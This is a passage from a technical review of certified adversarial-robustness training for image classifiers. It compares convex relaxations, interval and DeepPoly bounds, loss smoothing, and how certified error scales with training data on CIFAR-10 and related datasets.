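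Increasing the radius ε widened the difference in both clean and attack error. So did moving the spheres closer together, which gave differences of up to 30 points in clean error and 35 points in attack error. A convex relaxation covers more outputs than the real perturbations can produce. When the classes are close, this larger region is more likely to cross the boundary that a good classifier needs, and training then penalises a network that is already correct.

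The direction of the perturbations matters too. De Bartolomeis and colleagues limited the adversary to k random perpendicular directions. With more directions, at least one is likely to align more closely with the shortest path to the decision boundary. The difference grew with k, up to 25 points in clean error and 45 in robust error on the spheres, and 15 and 5 on CIFAR-10. A search along each line finds the worst perturbation, so a weak attack cannot explain the result. However, adding directions also gives the adversary more perturbations to choose from, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of direction.

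De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute all three effects to unstable units, the only ReLUs for which a linear relaxation is inexact. The number of unstable units during training rose with the radius, the closeness of the classes and the alignment of the perturbations. This supports the explanation but does not test it directly, because nobody can change the number of unstable units while keeping everything else about a network fixed, as the paper acknowledges.

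### How much have later methods narrowed the difference?

AD-CERT allows a direct comparison, because each certified network has the same architecture as its adversarially trained teacher. This table shows how much higher the certified network's error is, in percentage points, together with its certified error:

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Added clean error | Added attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
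| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 19.9 | 5.3 | 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 71.8% |

On TinyImageNet, the certified network's attack error is 2 points higher, but it has guarantees on 28% of the images. In the 2023 comparison, certified training raised error on the same dataset by up to 20 points, although with other architectures and hyperparameters. The clean error at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is still the largest drawback.

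Methods that rely only on attacks have also improved. Brau and colleagues cite an attack error of 26% on CIFAR-10 for a network that Brian Bartoldson and others trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson's group predicts that the error from this approach will level off at about 10%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

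A tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss, so one would expect it to train better networks. For ℓ∞ perturbations, researchers have often found the opposite. Balauca and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST with three bounds and measured certified error at a radius of 0.1. They used one complete verifier for every network, so the differences come from training:

| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Ordinary gradients | Smoothing with PGPE | Smoothing with RGS |
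|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.55 | 8.8% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.68 | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 8.1% |

When networks are trained with ordinary gradients, the loosest bound gives the lowest certified error. Balauca and colleagues, following earlier work by Nikola Jovanović and others and by Sungyoon Lee and others, attribute this to the shape of the loss. Tight bounds can jump or vary steeply as the weights change, and they can give the loss many poor local minima.

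A single ReLU is enough to make DeepPoly's bound jump. Let the margin be max(0, x + w) + 1, where w is a weight and x lies between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest margin is exactly 1, which interval arithmetic finds. DeepPoly replaces the ReLU's lower edge with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. It picks slope 0 for w ≤ 0, which gives the exact bound of 1, but slope 1 for w just above 0, which drops the bound to w, almost zero. A gradient step from w = 0.01 would raise w to improve the bound, because the gradient doesn't reflect the jump at w = 0.

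Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. This average has no jumps, and Balauca and colleagues prove that smoothing makes local minima less sharp. The amount of noise has to suit the network. For one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

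They approximate the average in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of weight vectors on opposite sides of the current one and moves towards the better side, so it needs no gradients. RGS averages the gradients at a few nearby points. RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, and with two points it only doubles the training time, but it may not follow the smoothed loss precisely at points where the original loss jumps.

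With either kind of smoothing, the order in the table reverses and the tightest bound performs best. The first table in this section shows the same benefit on CIFAR-10, where DeepPoly with RGS beat MTL-IBP on clean, attack and certified error in a network of the same size. But at a radius of 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE had a certified error of 77.8% on a small network, while intervals with ordinary gradients had 74.3%. DeepPoly is also too computationally demanding for the larger networks that the best interval-based methods use, so smoothing has not yet produced the lowest certified error overall.

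Another advantage of intervals is that training can make them tight. The AD-CERT paper cites work by Yuhao Mao and others, who found that interval bounds lose little precision on networks trained with them but lose more on networks trained in other ways.

Tighter bounds sometimes give better results than looser ones. In the experiments of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, the tight COAP relaxation was the best certified method on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. For ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255, it had an attack error of 44.7%, against 68.0% for intervals and 84.9% for Fast-IBP. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2020 that intervals perform poorly against ℓ2 adversaries on convolutional networks. This is probably because a box is a poor approximation of an ℓ2 ball in high dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are about 55 times as far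 from the centre as the ball's surface.

### From the training sample to the test set

The generalisation gap can be large in certified training. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its certified error was 7% on the training set and 38% on the test set, a gap of 31 points. A standard network had a clean error of 0% on the training set and 6% on the test set.

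Capacity is not the current obstacle to robustness for Lipschitz networks trained on 50,000 images, although some researchers had suspected that these networks lack the capacity to fit the data robustly. A larger dataset may need larger networks. Prach and Lampert tested capacity by training without data augmentation for 3,000 passes, using a loss with a large target margin. A fully connected network reached almost zero certified error on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Its test error was far higher at every radius.

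So certified training can overfit in the sense of fitting the training sample much better than new data. "Robust overfitting" often means more specifically that test error starts to rise as training continues. This happened with adversarial training in the experiment by Bennouna and colleagues described earlier. When Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks for longer on a fixed dataset, certified test error kept falling, though by less and less. They used data augmentation and did not compare certified and adversarial training under the same conditions, so their result does not show that certified training is immune to robust overfitting.

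### Why robust classifiers may need more data

Prach and Lampert explain the gap with an artificial example. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, and the tiny coordinate has the same sign as the label. A linear classifier that uses only the tiny coordinate classifies every clean input correctly. But an adversary can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of every combination of the large ones.

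With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and no method can do better than chance on the rest. Any method's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible label functions, is therefore at most about 50.6%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 is less extreme but has a similar structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions in the input space ordered by how much the images vary along them. All errors below are on test images:

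| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean error, standard network | Certified error, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 9% | 39% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 15% | 91% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 14% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 6% | 38% |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, but a standard network classifies 85% of the test images correctly from them alone. A certified classifier does no better than chance on them, because the allowed perturbation can erase differences that small. On the first 16 components, the Lipschitz network's certified error was 36% on training images and 69% on test images, so it could fit them robustly to some extent, but much of what it learned did not generalise to the test images.

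### What does doubling the data buy?

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of the amount of data. They made k times as many passes over a subset 1/k the size, which kept the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data lowered certified test error by about five percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Convolutional and fully connected networks performed similarly once trained for long enough.

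This rate cannot continue indefinitely, because error cannot fall below zero. The curve flattens on MNIST, where the error is already low, and starts almost flat on CIFAR-100, because networks trained on small samples do little better than chance. If the rate held on CIFAR-10, lowering the certified error from 38% to the standard network's clean error of 6% would take 6.4 doublings of the training set, to about 4.2 million images.

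Prach and Lampert offer an intuition for the logarithmic curve. If a prediction depends only on the few training images nearest to the test image, the chance that the nth training image is among them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of n. They also estimate from the distances between images that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ examples for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1.

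Researchers have extended the dataset with CIFAR-10-style images generated by diffusion models. Prach and Lampert added up to a million of these and found that certified error kept falling, but by less and less when the network stayed the same size. They cite a more carefully designed Lipschitz network by Kai Hu and others, which reached a certified error of 21.9% with a million extra images. If error had fallen from 38% by five points with each doubling of the training data, it would have been about 16%. Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to eight points, and cite a 2024 study of this approach by Thomas Altstidl and others.

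Hu's group filtered its generated images with a model trained on 940 million images, so part of the improvement may come from that outside data. Generated images also do not come from the population that the classifier will face, so, unlike new photographs from that population, they cannot count towards the sample size n in a generalisation bound.

### Underfitting, loose certificates or poor generalisation?

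A high certified test error can have different causes, and test figures alone may not separate them. Consider three hypothetical networks:

| Network | Training attack error | Training certified error | Test certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 57% | 62% |
| B | 10% | 45% | 48% |
| C | 5% | 7% | 38% |

Network A underfits. Attacks succeed on most of its training images, so a better verifier would reduce its certified training error by at most two points. More data of the same kind would mainly close the five-point gap between the training and test sets. To fit the training set better, Network A needs a less restrictive loss, better optimisation or a larger network.

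Network B may already be robust on most of its training images, since only 10% have known adversarial examples. The first step is to run a stronger attack and a tighter verifier. If the certificates are loose, putting more weight on the certified part of the loss could help, even if it raises attack error slightly.

Network C has the certified errors that Prach and Lampert measured. It fits its training data but does poorly on new images, so the natural fix is more data or stronger augmentation. A tighter verifier could lower its certified training error by at most two percentage points.

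For AD-CERT at 8/255, certified and attack error on test images differ by 0.9 points, so loose certificates cannot be the main problem. We would need the network's training error to tell whether it resembles A or C. Balauca and colleagues argue that interval-based training restricts networks so strongly that it limits their effective capacity, which would make A the closer match.
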